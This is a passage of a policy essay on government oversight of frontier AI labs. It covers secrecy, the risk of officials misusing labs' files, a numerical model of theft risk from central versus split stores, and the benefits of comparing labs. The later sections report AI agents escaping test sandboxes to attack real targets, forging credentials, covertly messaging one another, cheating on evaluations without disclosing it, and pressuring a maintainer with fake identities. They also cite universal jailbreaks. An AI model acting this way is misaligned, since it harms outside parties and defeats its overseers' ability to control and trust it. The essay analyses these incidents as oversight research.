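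This problem gets worse as the overseer covers more labs, and the public is likely to see less of its work as it compares them more. Officials could probably release part of a report on one lab after removing that lab's secrets. But a report that ranks five labs contains five companies' secrets, often in the same sentence, and removing them all may leave nothing readable.

Protect Democracy argues that secret rules also keep Congress from overseeing a program whose terms it hasn't seen, courts from reviewing decisions they can't identify, and excluded companies from finding out why officials excluded them. The complaint also compares the government with OpenAI. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page report on the incident, and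 two outside groups had published their own analysis. These groups still don't know whether the government's framework tests for the same failure.

Secrecy also affects labs unequally, because the government showed the framework to only some companies. Semafor reported that more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. According to The Next Web, they argued that secrecy helps the biggest labs, since smaller and open-source developers mostly weren't shown the framework.

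The complaint seeks the unclassified rules and terms and the names of the participants, but not the classified benchmarks. That limit is reasonable, since a spy would learn very little about a lab's weaknesses from rules on who may read or receive its file. Whether to release the names of trusted partners is harder to decide, but officials could publish how they choose those partners, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment* proposes.

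FOIA is also too slow to keep up with AI development. The government's backlog of requests reached a record high in fiscal year 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier*, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer even simple ones. Several new models could come out in that time.

Congress can get information more easily than the public can, because FOIA's exemptions don't apply to it. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts more congressional oversight in the coming year and advises AI companies to review their past dealings with the government. A committee that obtained an overseer's files could check the overseer's work far better than the public can. But the committee would then also hold the files, and its members might have political reasons to publish parts of them.

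### When other officials use the files

Labs may also worry about what the government itself will do with their information. An intelligence agency could use a jailbreak report to get a model to help with hacking, or a political appointee could threaten a lab with its incident record.

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) study AI chips that could report how their owners use them. They warn that a government body monitoring such chips could learn a great deal about companies and the public, and might use that knowledge for surveillance or to suppress legitimate work. Even an honest monitor would attract attackers who wanted the same information. Labs that feared leaks might also develop their models faster to stay ahead of whoever received the leaked information. But O'Gara and colleagues are unsure how much chip monitoring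 would add to the surveillance tools authoritarian governments already have.

An overseer's files contain less about the public than chip monitoring could reveal, but more about which labs are vulnerable to pressure. While a single lab's file shows an official that one company's safeguards are weak, the combined file also shows which company is furthest behind and most needs a favorable decision, so the official can play the labs against each other.

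The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that American labs are already exposed to pressure from the executive branch. Every body able to evaluate frontier models belongs to that branch, which also buys the labs' products, grants export licenses for chips and enforces antitrust law. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier labs worth up to $200 million each. The foundation's paper *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* focuses mainly on the risk that officials could get a lab to build a model that secretly favors them. Officials might not have to ask, since companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants.

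In June 2026, the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models worldwide within 90 minutes, according to Protect Democracy's complaint. It lifted the controls on June 30. No published rule would have stopped the department from using CAISI's test results in this decision, though there is no public evidence that it did.

O'Gara and colleagues think that legal limits can reduce the danger. The law could define who may see which information, in what circumstances, and what they may do with it. Judges could review officials' decisions. Advisory boards, whistleblower protections and public reports would make abuse easier to detect. They also suggest that companies should always know what information they are sharing and consent to sharing it. For an overseer, that could mean telling a lab whenever another agency asks for its file.

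These limits would work only if someone outside the overseer could tell when officials broke them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that engineering alone can't resolve the conflict between strong monitoring and privacy. It warns that established AI companies could also capture a central monitor and use it against smaller rivals. Secret rules make both kinds of abuse harder to prove.

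The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to set up an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress. It would have less reason to overlook a model that favored the president. But it would need deep access to the labs' models, and if it kept its own files on every lab, a spy would have a second combined set of files to steal. An outside body that only checked how officials used the regulator's files could hold much less information. It could inspect a log of who had opened each file and for what purpose, and ask why an export official had been reading a lab's safety case, without reading the safety case itself.

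## Estimating the loss from one store and from several

When a lab gives an overseer a copy of its file, a thief has a second place to steal it from. A simple model can estimate how much this adds to the loss and help show whether five offices that each hold one lab's file would be safer than one office that holds all five. The model's percentages are all illustrative.

### A model with five labs

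Let p be the chance that someone steals a lab's file from the lab in a given year, and r the chance that someone steals it from the overseer, whether by hacking or through an insider. If the two thefts are independent, the file stays secret with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r).

Suppose each of five labs has a 10% chance per year of having its file stolen (p), one overseer has a 5% chance per year of being broken into (r), and anyone who breaks into the overseer takes all five files. Each file's yearly risk rises from 10% to 14.5%. The increase is less than 5 points because in some years the same file is stolen from both the lab and the overseer. The expected number of files lost each year rises from 0.5 to 0.725.

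With an overseer, the chance of losing at least one file rises only from 41% to 44%. But the chance of losing all five rises from 0.001% to about 5%, because a thief needs one successful break-in instead of five in the same year. In the worst 5% of years, the labs would lose all five files with an overseer, compared with 2.2 on average without one.

The estimate so far gives the overseer's copy the same value as the lab's own records, but those records usually include code and model weights that the overseer never receives. If the copy has only a fifth of that value, the overseer's contribution to the expected loss falls from 0.225 files a year to 0.045.

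The 10% risk for labs may be too low if the thief is a government. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reported that security assessments placed both companies below level 3 on a five-level scale from RAND, a research institute. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, citing the Financial Times, put them "at or just below" level 3, which is enough to keep out criminals but not skilled government hackers. The scale measures how well a lab protects its weights, so it is only a rough guide to how safe the lab's other files are.

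If p were 30%, the overseer would add 0.175 files to the expected loss instead of 0.225, because more of the files would be stolen from the labs anyway. The chance of losing all five would still rise from 0.2% to 5.2%, and would then depend almost entirely on the overseer's security.

### One office or five

A thief with all five files can also compare them, which may make the set worth more than the five files separately. Let B be this extra value, measured in single-lab files. If B is 2, the full set is worth seven files instead of five. With r at 5%, the extra value adds about 0.05 × B to the expected yearly loss with one overseer.

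Now suppose each lab has its own office, and a thief has to break into each office separately.

| Arrangement | Expected files lost per year | Chance of losing at least one | Chance of losing all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 0.5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| One office, r = 5% | 0.725 | 44% | 5% |
| One office, r = 10% | 0.95 | 47% | 10% |
| Five offices, r = 5% each | 0.725 | 54% | 0.006% |
| Five offices, r = 15% each | 1.175 | 74% | 0.07% |

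If every office has the same 5% risk of theft, splitting the files among several offices doesn't change the expected number lost. Thefts become more frequent but smaller, and a thief almost never gets the full set. Splitting is therefore better if the full set is worth more to a thief than the total value of its separate parts.

If small offices are easier to break into, and each has a 15% risk compared with 5% for a central office, they lose an average of 0.45 more files a year. The central office is better unless B exceeds about 9, which would make the full set worth 14 files instead of five. But if the central office attracts more attackers because it holds more, and its risk rises to 10%, the threshold falls to about 2.3.

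The threshold is approximately 4.5 × (small office's risk − central office's risk) ÷ central office's risk. The 4.5 is the number of labs times the chance that a lab keeps its own file safe. If small offices had a risk of 8% and the central one 5%, the threshold would be only 2.7.

B is hard to estimate. In the earlier example of four invented labs, learning which lab leads added a bonus of only about three-quarters of a file. Learning of a weakness that every lab shares could add much more. Still, a bonus of 9 seems high for most of what an overseer holds, and 2.3 seems more plausible.

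These thresholds compare average losses, so they suit a government that considers one loss of five files exactly as bad as five losses of one file. A government that worries more about disasters would prefer to split the files in more cases. Even with a risk of 15% each, the five small offices together lose an average of 3.3 files in the worst 5% of years, compared with five for the central office.

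### Would a small office be easier to break into?

A central office has more to protect, so it has reason to spend more on security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much an organization should spend. Without extra security, its expected loss is the chance of an attack, times the chance that the attack succeeds, times the damage. Spending lowers the chance of success, but each additional dollar helps less than the one before, so the organization should stop when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. The best amount to spend rises with the value of the information.

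In the simplest of their formulas, the chance that an attack succeeds is v/(αz + 1), where v is the chance without extra spending, z is the amount spent and α is how effective the spending is. At the best level of spending, this chance is √(v/(αL)), where L is the chance of an attack times the damage. Making a store worth five times as much therefore divides its risk by √5, or about 2.2. If a small office had a risk of 15%, a central office would have a risk of 6.7%, and the threshold for B would be about 5.6.

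This favors a central office, but it assumes that the office's budget matches the value of its files. An agency's budget may have little to do with what a spy would pay for its files. Gordon and Loeb also found that, for two families of formulas, spending should never exceed about 37% of the expected loss. An overseer shouldn't use that figure as a cap, because the model excludes catastrophic losses and national assets.

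Central offices can also use staff and data more efficiently. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cites Google's spam filter, which protects individuals better than filters they could build themselves because Google can keep improving it with data from many users. Similarly, one security team watching one network might notice an intruder that five smaller teams would miss.

Some evidence for this comes from American universities. Liu, Huang and Lucas (2020), in *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches*, studied 504 of them over four years and found fewer breaches at those that made IT decisions centrally. The relationship was stronger at universities with more varied systems. However, centralizing decisions is different from centralizing files. Five offices could follow one set of security rules, and perhaps share a security team, while each kept its own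 lab's file.

Studies of companies mostly point the other way. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) compared breached companies with 4,950 firms listed on American stock exchanges and found that the frequency of breaches rose with a company's market value to the power of 0.6. By that rule, a company worth five times as much as another suffers about 2.6 times as many breaches, so it is breached more often than one smaller company but less often than five smaller companies combined.

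Even this slower rise would count against a central office, because each breach there exposes five files. If a small office had a 5% risk, the rule would give the central office about 13%, and the expected loss would be 1.09 files a year instead of 0.725. The rise might be smaller in practice, since many breaches at large companies expose only part of their data. Wheatley and colleagues suggest this is because intruders break into one subunit at a time.

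The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) found a weaker effect of size. Companies with over $100 billion in revenue were at least ten thousand times larger than those with under $10 million, but their risk of a publicly recorded incident was less than six times higher. At that rate, a fivefold increase in size would raise the risk by about a third at most.

Defenses may explain why the risk rises so slowly. The Office of Financial Research's *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025) used scores from a security ratings firm and found that larger companies were more exposed to attack, but the largest compensated with big security budgets. Companies with revenue between $1 million and $10 million were the least prepared, because they were rich enough to attract attackers but often couldn't afford strong defenses. An AI overseer could be in the same position. The American testing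 center, for example, has a budget of $10 million and may hold files that a foreign government would spend much more to get.

None of these studies measured theft from a regulator by spies, and large companies differ from small ones in many ways besides how much data they hold. But together they give little reason to expect a central office to have only a third of a small office's risk. If the risks are about equal, five offices are safer, at least from theft.

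### How a spy chooses a target

In the model so far, attacks on the overseer come on top of attacks on the labs. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that foreign spies already target the labs, which have responded by hiring from American intelligence agencies. However, a spy who switched to the overseer might leave the labs alone.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service attempts one break-in a year, picks one of five labs at random and succeeds half the time. Each lab then has a 10% risk of losing its file each year, and the expected loss is 0.5 files a year, as in the original model. Now suppose an overseer opens with a copy of each lab's file, and each copy is worth a fifth as much as the original. The five copies together are worth as much as one lab's file, so if the overseer is as easy to break into as a lab, the service gains nothing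 by switching to it and the expected loss stays at 0.5 files a year.

Suppose the full set carries a bonus worth one lab's records. The overseer's store is then worth twice as much as one lab's records, so the spy will prefer it unless the chance of success there is below 25%. If the chance is 50%, the spy switches to the overseer and the expected loss doubles to 1. To avoid becoming the preferred target, this overseer would need defenses that fail less than half as often as a lab's.

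Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive a similar threshold for attacks on AI agents that all depend on one underlying model. The attacker can hit the shared model, which harms every user, or a separate target that harms only one. The attacker prefers the shared model when the number of users exceeds

K* = (C + λv) / (λM)

where C is the extra cost of attacking the shared model, including the expected punishment, v is the value of the separate target, M is the value of each user reached through the shared model, and λ is how much the attacker cares about the prize compared with the cost.

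To apply this to AI oversight, let v be the value of one lab's own records and M the value of the overseer's copy of them. If the copy is worth a fifth as much and the two targets take the same resources to attack, K* is 5. A spy would be indifferent between the two targets if there were five labs and would prefer the overseer if there were six. Any extra value from having the full set of records, which the formula leaves out, would make the overseer the better target with fewer labs.

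Raising the cost of attacking the overseer raises the threshold, but it does little to deter an attacker who hardly cares about cost. For such an attacker, the threshold approaches v/M however costly the defenses are to overcome. Some governments may be close to this type, though defenses that make the attack fail would still work against them.

A more valuable store may also attract more attacks, which can cancel the benefit of its larger security budget. In Gordon and Loeb's simplest formula, a store worth five times as much has a risk 2.2 times lower if the number of attacks stays the same. If attacks also become five times as likely, the office spends even more on security, but its yearly risk is the same as a small office's. Splitting the files would then be better for any positive bonus.

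Small offices might escape attention when attacks are expensive. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) models the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and exploiting a flaw. This explains why criminals rarely attack software with few users. As AI makes flaws cheaper to find, having its own unusual software will protect a small office less.

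### When one flaw exposes several files

Breaches at different labs may not be independent, because the labs use some of the same software and suppliers. Mercor, for example, supplies training data to several labs, and Meta suspended its work with the company after a breach there, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that a single flaw exposes all five labs, while each lab's total risk stays at 10%. Without an overseer, the expected loss is still 0.5 files, but the chance of losing all five is now 3% instead of 0.001%. Adding an overseer with an independent 5% risk raises that chance to 7.9%. The overseer still adds almost five percentage points, but a thief already had a realistic chance of getting everything without it.

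If the same flaw also exposes the overseer, and the overseer's total risk stays at 5%, the chance of losing all five is only 5%. The expected loss rises by 0.09 files instead of 0.225, because in many of the years when a thief breaks into the overseer, the same flaw has already exposed the labs. This doesn't justify copying the labs' software, since each additional flawed program would normally raise the overseer's total risk.

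Shared flaws weaken the case for five offices much more. Suppose the five offices buy the same file system, which has a 3% chance each year of a flaw that exposes them all. If each office's total risk is 5%, the chance of losing the full set rises from 0.006% to 3%. If each office's total risk is 15%, a central office with a 5% risk is better unless B exceeds about 23, up from 9. Five offices on one government cloud might therefore be little safer than a single office.

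Using different software in each office would help, but less against a strong attacker. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) simulated programs that each had ten versions and varied how often versions shared a vulnerability. The more often they did, the fewer exploits an attacker needed. Sharing made no difference against an attacker who could exploit any vulnerability, and a state with a large stock of exploits may come close to that.

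Organizations can affect one another's security even without sharing software. Nagaraj and Lee draw on Kunreuther and Heal's 2003 work on interdependent security. In that work, one organization's weak protection raises the risk to others, so each spends less on security than would be best for the group. A lab that reduced its own risk to zero would still face a 5% risk through the overseer. Most of the harm from that breach would fall on the labs and the public, so the overseer has less reason to prevent it than they do. If labs think the overseer will leak their files, they may see less reason to protect their own copies.

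### Inputs nobody has measured

No published figures appear to exist for an AI overseer's yearly risk. The Cyentia Institute puts the chance of a publicly recorded incident at 9.3% a year for a typical firm and 10.9% for a public body. These figures are close to the model's 10%, but they include ransomware, fraud and accidents as well as theft, and they leave out intrusions that never become public. They are also upper-bound estimates, because they are calculated only from organizations that have had at least one recorded incident.

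Even a complete record of past breaches could mislead. Nagaraj and Lee point out that most incidents come from attackers who want money and choose easier targets, so the record is weak evidence about the rare attacker who wants to hit the shared target. Breached companies also have reasons to stay quiet. The Office of Financial Research notes that reporting an attack can hurt a firm's reputation and encourage further attacks.

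The value of the files is just as uncertain. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) notes that researchers lack specific data on how much sensitive information firms hold and what it is worth. For AI oversight, nobody has measured what fraction of a lab's secrets the overseer's copy contains, or how much more five labs' files are worth together than separately. It is also unclear how many attacks on an overseer would replace attacks on labs, and how often one flaw would expose several labs.

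Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to narrow. A government could hire testers to attack the overseer and the labs with the same resources and compare how often they succeeded. It could also give analysts one lab's file, then all five, and measure how much better they answered questions a rival might ask with the full set. Neither test would show how often spies will attack, but both would improve on the guesses used here.

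### How large the benefit of oversight must be

Until someone measures these inputs, the model is more useful for finding how much oversight would have to achieve to be worth the risk. Let s be the value of the overseer's copy as a fraction of the lab's own records, and measure everything, including B, in the value of one lab's records. With five labs, the overseer adds about

5 × (1 − p) × r × s + r × B

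to the expected yearly loss. The benefit of oversight has to be greater than this. With p at 10%, the break-even benefits are:

| Value of the overseer's copies | r = 5% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the labs' own records, no bonus | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| Equal to the labs' own records, bonus of 1 | 0.275 | 0.55 |
| A fifth of the labs' own records, no bonus | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| A fifth of the labs' own records, bonus of 1 | 0.095 | 0.19 |

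If the main benefit of oversight is preventing accidents, how much it must lower their probability depends on how bad an accident would be. In the last row, with r at 5%, oversight would have to lower the yearly probability of a serious AI accident by about 0.1 percentage points if the accident would do as much harm as the theft of 100 labs' records, and by about 1 point if it would do only as much harm as the theft of ten labs' records. People who expect AI accidents to be catastrophic will therefore find the added risk of theft much easier to accept than people who don't.

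Oversight could also offset the risk it adds by making the labs more secure. If the overseer's copies were as valuable as the labs' own records and carried no bonus, its advice would have to cut each lab's risk from 10% to about 5.3%. If the copies were worth a fifth as much, a cut to 9.1% would be enough, or to 8.1% with a bonus of 1. An overseer might plausibly achieve these smaller cuts by finding one serious security problem at each lab.

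These figures compare a central overseer with no overseer. Five separate offices could also test models and give security advice. If they were as secure as the central office and shared no flaws, choosing the central office would add only the bonus term, r × B, to the expected loss. With r at 5% and B at 1, that is 0.05 labs' records a year, so being able to compare the labs would have to be worth at least that much to justify the central office.

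## What one overseer gains from seeing every lab

To justify its extra theft risk, a central overseer has to do things that separate offices can't, or do the same things better or more cheaply.

### Comparing labs with the same test

In the example of the four invented labs, the scores were comparable only because the tests matched. A central overseer can attack every lab's filters with the same methods and effort. Separate offices could agree on a common test, but their testers would still differ in skill, which matters a lot in finding jailbreaks.

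The best public example is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had tested more than 30 frontier systems in two years and, before the report, had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies.

The findings on safeguards depended most on seeing several labs. AISI's experts timed how long they needed to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. For questions about biological misuse, they jailbroke one model in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique, but needed over 7 hours and a new technique for another released six months later. Progress over time could explain that gap, but AISI also found large differences among very recent models from different companies, which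 it attributed mostly to how much effort each company had put into its defenses. A lab whose model was jailbroken in 10 minutes could not have learned from its own results that this was unusually fast.

AISI named no models or companies in these comparisons. It used labels such as "Model A", combined results from many models, and often charted only the best score so far. But the charts plot models by public release date, so a reader who knows when the labs released their models can probably guess which one set a new record. That does little harm when the chart shows ability, since anyone can test a released model, but it could matter when the chart shows a weak safeguard that the company hasn't fixed. A drawback of anonymity is that customers can't tell which company's defenses are weak.

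The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) promised regular editions. By mid-November 2026 it had not listed a second edition in its *Updates on AISI's work*, although it had published several studies that name the models.

### Finding failures that several labs share

AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. This was not a flaw that one lab could fix, so a government can't count on any lab's safeguards to stop a determined expert.

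The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported another shared failure in July 2026. AISI gave hacking tasks to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five sometimes went outside the task or broke its rules. GPT-5.4 did so in about 14% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time.

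A lab that catches its own model cheating may blame a badly designed test or a quirk of its training. Although two labs are a small sample, cheating by models at both makes a common cause more likely, such as rewarding agents for results without checking how they got them.

CAISI, the American center, said it also found cheating by using a tool to search its old test transcripts. An overseer can do this only if it keeps the transcripts. Deleting them promptly protects them from theft, but then the overseer can't search them later for failures that nobody was looking for when the tests were run.

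### Warning other labs

If Alder finds a jailbreak, it has little reason to tell its competitors, and it might fear that one of them would make the weakness public. A single overseer can try the jailbreak on the other labs' models and warn the labs whose models it works on, without saying who found it. Separate overseers would have to send the method to each other, and each would then hold a copy.

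The overseer needs the whole method, not just a summary, to reproduce the attack, and that method is also what a thief would most want.

The UK government (2025) credits AISI with helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems are widely used. It is unclear how often a weakness at one lab has led AISI to warn another.

### Noticing when the whole field crosses a threshold

A government's options depend on how many labs have a model with a dangerous ability. If only one lab has an unreleased model that can talk a novice through a dangerous experiment, officials can ask that lab to hold it back. If every lab has such a model, holding one back achieves little, and the government may do better to work on defenses outside the labs.

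AISI saw this kind of change when it tested how well models help troubleshoot laboratory experiments. A model first beat human experts in mid-2024, and by the time of the Trends Report, every frontier model AISI tested could do so.

Results from many labs also help a government estimate how long it has before a dangerous capability becomes publicly available. In a mid-2026 study of hacking ability, the UK AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. An official who learns that a closed model has a worrying new hacking skill can therefore expect a downloadable model to have it within months, and gets more notice by seeing the closed model before its release.

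### Using experts and buildings once

Good tests take a lot of work. For chemistry and biology, AISI built two private sets of more than 280 questions each, set human baselines with people who had PhDs or similar experience, and checked some of the models' written procedures in a real laboratory. Five separate offices would each have to repeat this work or borrow another office's tests.

Skilled testers also get better performance from a model. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the software that let one model act as an agent, which raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. A less skilled office would have underrated the model. The UK AI Security Institute pointed out in 2024 that government testers can also draw on national-security information that others lack. Few people have both the clearance and the technical skill, so spreading them over five offices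 would be wasteful.

One well-defended building needs only one isolated network and one security team. In the loss model, a bigger store of information can justify stronger defenses, though it may also attract more attacks.

Neither saving requires a combined file. The same experts could test every lab's models in the same building and still keep each lab's results on a separate system. The case for combining the files has to rest on comparisons, shared failures, warnings and thresholds.

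### What a central body would have seen in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents taking hacking tests had gone after real targets outside the test. They published enough dates to check whether an overseer with everyone's reports would have noticed the problem sooner.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems | Nobody at Anthropic, until August |
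| From April | Three other Claude models did the same in separate incidents | Nobody at Anthropic, until late July |
| Late May | OpenAI agents got onto the internet and left messages for each other on an internal server | One OpenAI team |
| July 5 | OpenAI opened a security incident after agents caused an outage | Its security team, whose leaders did not know about the message board |
| July 11–12 | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which didn't know whose agents they were |
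| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |
| July 25–28 | Agents in an AISI test targeted real people and organizations | AISI from July 28, the public from August 4 |

Nobody could have reported the January and April incidents when they happened, because Anthropic hadn't noticed them. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first search of 141,006 test runs, which missed the January incident. After finding it, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts (Anthropic, 2026). An overseer would have needed to hold or search records on that scale to find these incidents itself.

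The best chance for an early warning came in late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet. An overseer who knew this could have asked other labs to check their own tests more than six weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic would probably have found something, since it identified three incidents within a day of starting its review in July. But the warning apparently didn't reach the people handling OpenAI's own response on July 5, so it might not have reached an outside body either.

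Matching reports would have saved less time. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face told the public and law enforcement on July 16 about an attack by an unknown AI agent, and OpenAI connected the attack to its models four days later. A body with both companies' reports might have made the connection sooner, but it would have to collect reports from companies like Hugging Face as well as from frontier labs.

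OpenAI's public announcement had most of the effect that a central warning would have had. Two days later, Anthropic began its review and stopped all its hacking evaluations. On July 30 it published its findings and urged other labs to run similar reviews. It also named Irregular, the company whose test environment had mistakenly been connected to the internet, so Irregular's other customers knew to check theirs. OpenAI's full report followed on August 26, along with independent analysis, but Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still left some things undisclosed.

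A lab's own account can be wrong, even when it publishes willingly. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models appeared to believe everything they attacked was part of a simulation. After further tests, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. An outside body with the transcripts could have questioned the first account earlier. METR now has that role under an agreement with Anthropic.

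### The overseer's own incident

Agents run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began attacking outsiders four days after OpenAI's announcement. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the labs' filters to measure what the models could do at their best, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

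AISI already had reasons to be careful. In its cheating study, published the same day as OpenAI's announcement, it described a model that ran code on an outside server to try to get into AISI's own test systems. AISI later admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough. It hadn't acted on what it knew, so more reports might not have helped. It has since changed its security.

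The incident let AISI compare the two companies' models, which neither company could have done alone. AISI recorded unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap may overstate the difference between the models, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. But Anthropic also found, in similar tests of its own models, that Mythos 5 was the most willing to take such actions.

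### Reporting duties decide what reaches the overseer

Even a central overseer with a legal right to incident reports would have missed much of this. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) analyzes whether state law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" using the same four categories. Three require actual harm, starting with bodily injury, so they don't apply to the breach.

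The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It has two further conditions:

- The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.
- It must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about evaluations was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill and had not planned for an attack on a real company. Deception was harder to judge, since the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. They considered the condition about catastrophe the hardest to meet, because the breach injured nobody and cost little.

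OpenAI's August report strengthens the case that the breach was reportable. It describes agents forging administrator credentials on OpenAI's own systems, which looks a lot like deception. But OpenAI learned such details by investigating, and Arnold and Llerena object that a law meant to produce information shouldn't require a lab to have that information before deciding whether to report.

Anthropic's incidents fit the fourth category less well. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it had done, and the models reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake. The laws apply to developers, so they would not cover AISI's incident.

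These laws also require reports to contain little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena want labs to report events that are unexpected or that reveal advanced abilities or security failures, even if nobody has been harmed. That duty would probably have covered OpenAI's discovery in late May. It would also give the overseer many accounts of security holes that the labs hadn't yet closed, and those accounts would provide most of the benefit of early reports and create most of the danger of losing them.

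### Public tests and direct exchange

Some comparisons require nothing from the labs' files. In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, launched a platform that grades models on data only NIST holds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). AISI took its Trends Report estimates of the gap between open and closed models from outside data. Its finding that more capable models are hardly any better defended came from a public competition.

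AI agents can exploit fully public tests. In the OpenAI incident, agents read the paper and code for their hacking test online, and most found a way to get the answer without solving the task. Keeping the questions private avoids this, but neither kind of test covers an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards removed, unless the lab cooperates.

Labs could also warn each other directly. Anthropic's quick response to OpenAI's announcement suggests that this works well for embarrassing incidents that are already over. It is less likely to work for an unfixed jailbreak, because the lab would have to describe it to competitors while its customers were still exposed.

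A mistake by a central overseer can also affect every result. AISI accidentally gave some of its agents an instruction that made the task look impossible to complete without breaking the rules, which may have pushed them toward misbehaving. If one office gives every lab the same faulty test, the results will all be wrong in the same way and will agree with each other. Five offices with their own tests would be more likely to notice the fault. A second tester is therefore worth having even if the first is excellent, though it needn't see all the information the first one holds.

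### The halt to CAISI's public reports

An overseer's findings help more people when it publishes them. In 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST warned that security flaws in the DeepSeek models could put application developers and consumers at risk. Developers could use the published report to choose a model.

In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out that month's executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that relied on unnamed sources and was relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also dates the halt to June, and ABC News was still describing the halt in November. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the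 Republican senator urged the White House to let CAISI publish again, arguing that its research helps companies build better models and benchmarks. Representative Khanna (2026), a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to justify the halt.

The halt was partial. CAISSI, as the center is now called, still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16. AISI also lists a joint assessment with the center of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, from around July. Both models are open-weight, and the reports revealed nothing that a lab had shared in confidence. Khanna nevertheless complained that the center was refusing to publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content.

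There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A published list of the hacking skills that worry the NSA would show an adversary what to work on, and a lab could train its models to do well on the tests. AISI also withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks. Several federal officials have publicly worried that giving the government early access to models would attract foreign spies, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. That risk is a reason to collect less information or guard it better, but it doesn't justify the halt, because an unpublished report is just as easy to steal.

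The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to a different kind of secrecy. Under the June order, the NSA director both helps set the classified threshold for a "covered" model and decides which models cross it, and no outside expert can catch errors. The Federation wants decisions about AI to rest on "verifiable evidence" instead of "institutional faith". It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

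This would let assessors check the government's work without publishing the benchmarks. It would take extra time and money, which the Federation considers manageable, and the assessors would become another target for spies if they kept copies of the files they checked. But they would not help the developers and customers who used to read CAISI's reports.

For models already on sale, publishing test results is better once the labs have fixed any weaknesses the results would expose, since a rival could run its own tests anyway. Each published report also slightly reduces the amount of secret information a thief could steal from the overseer.

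## Ways to oversee every lab while holding less information

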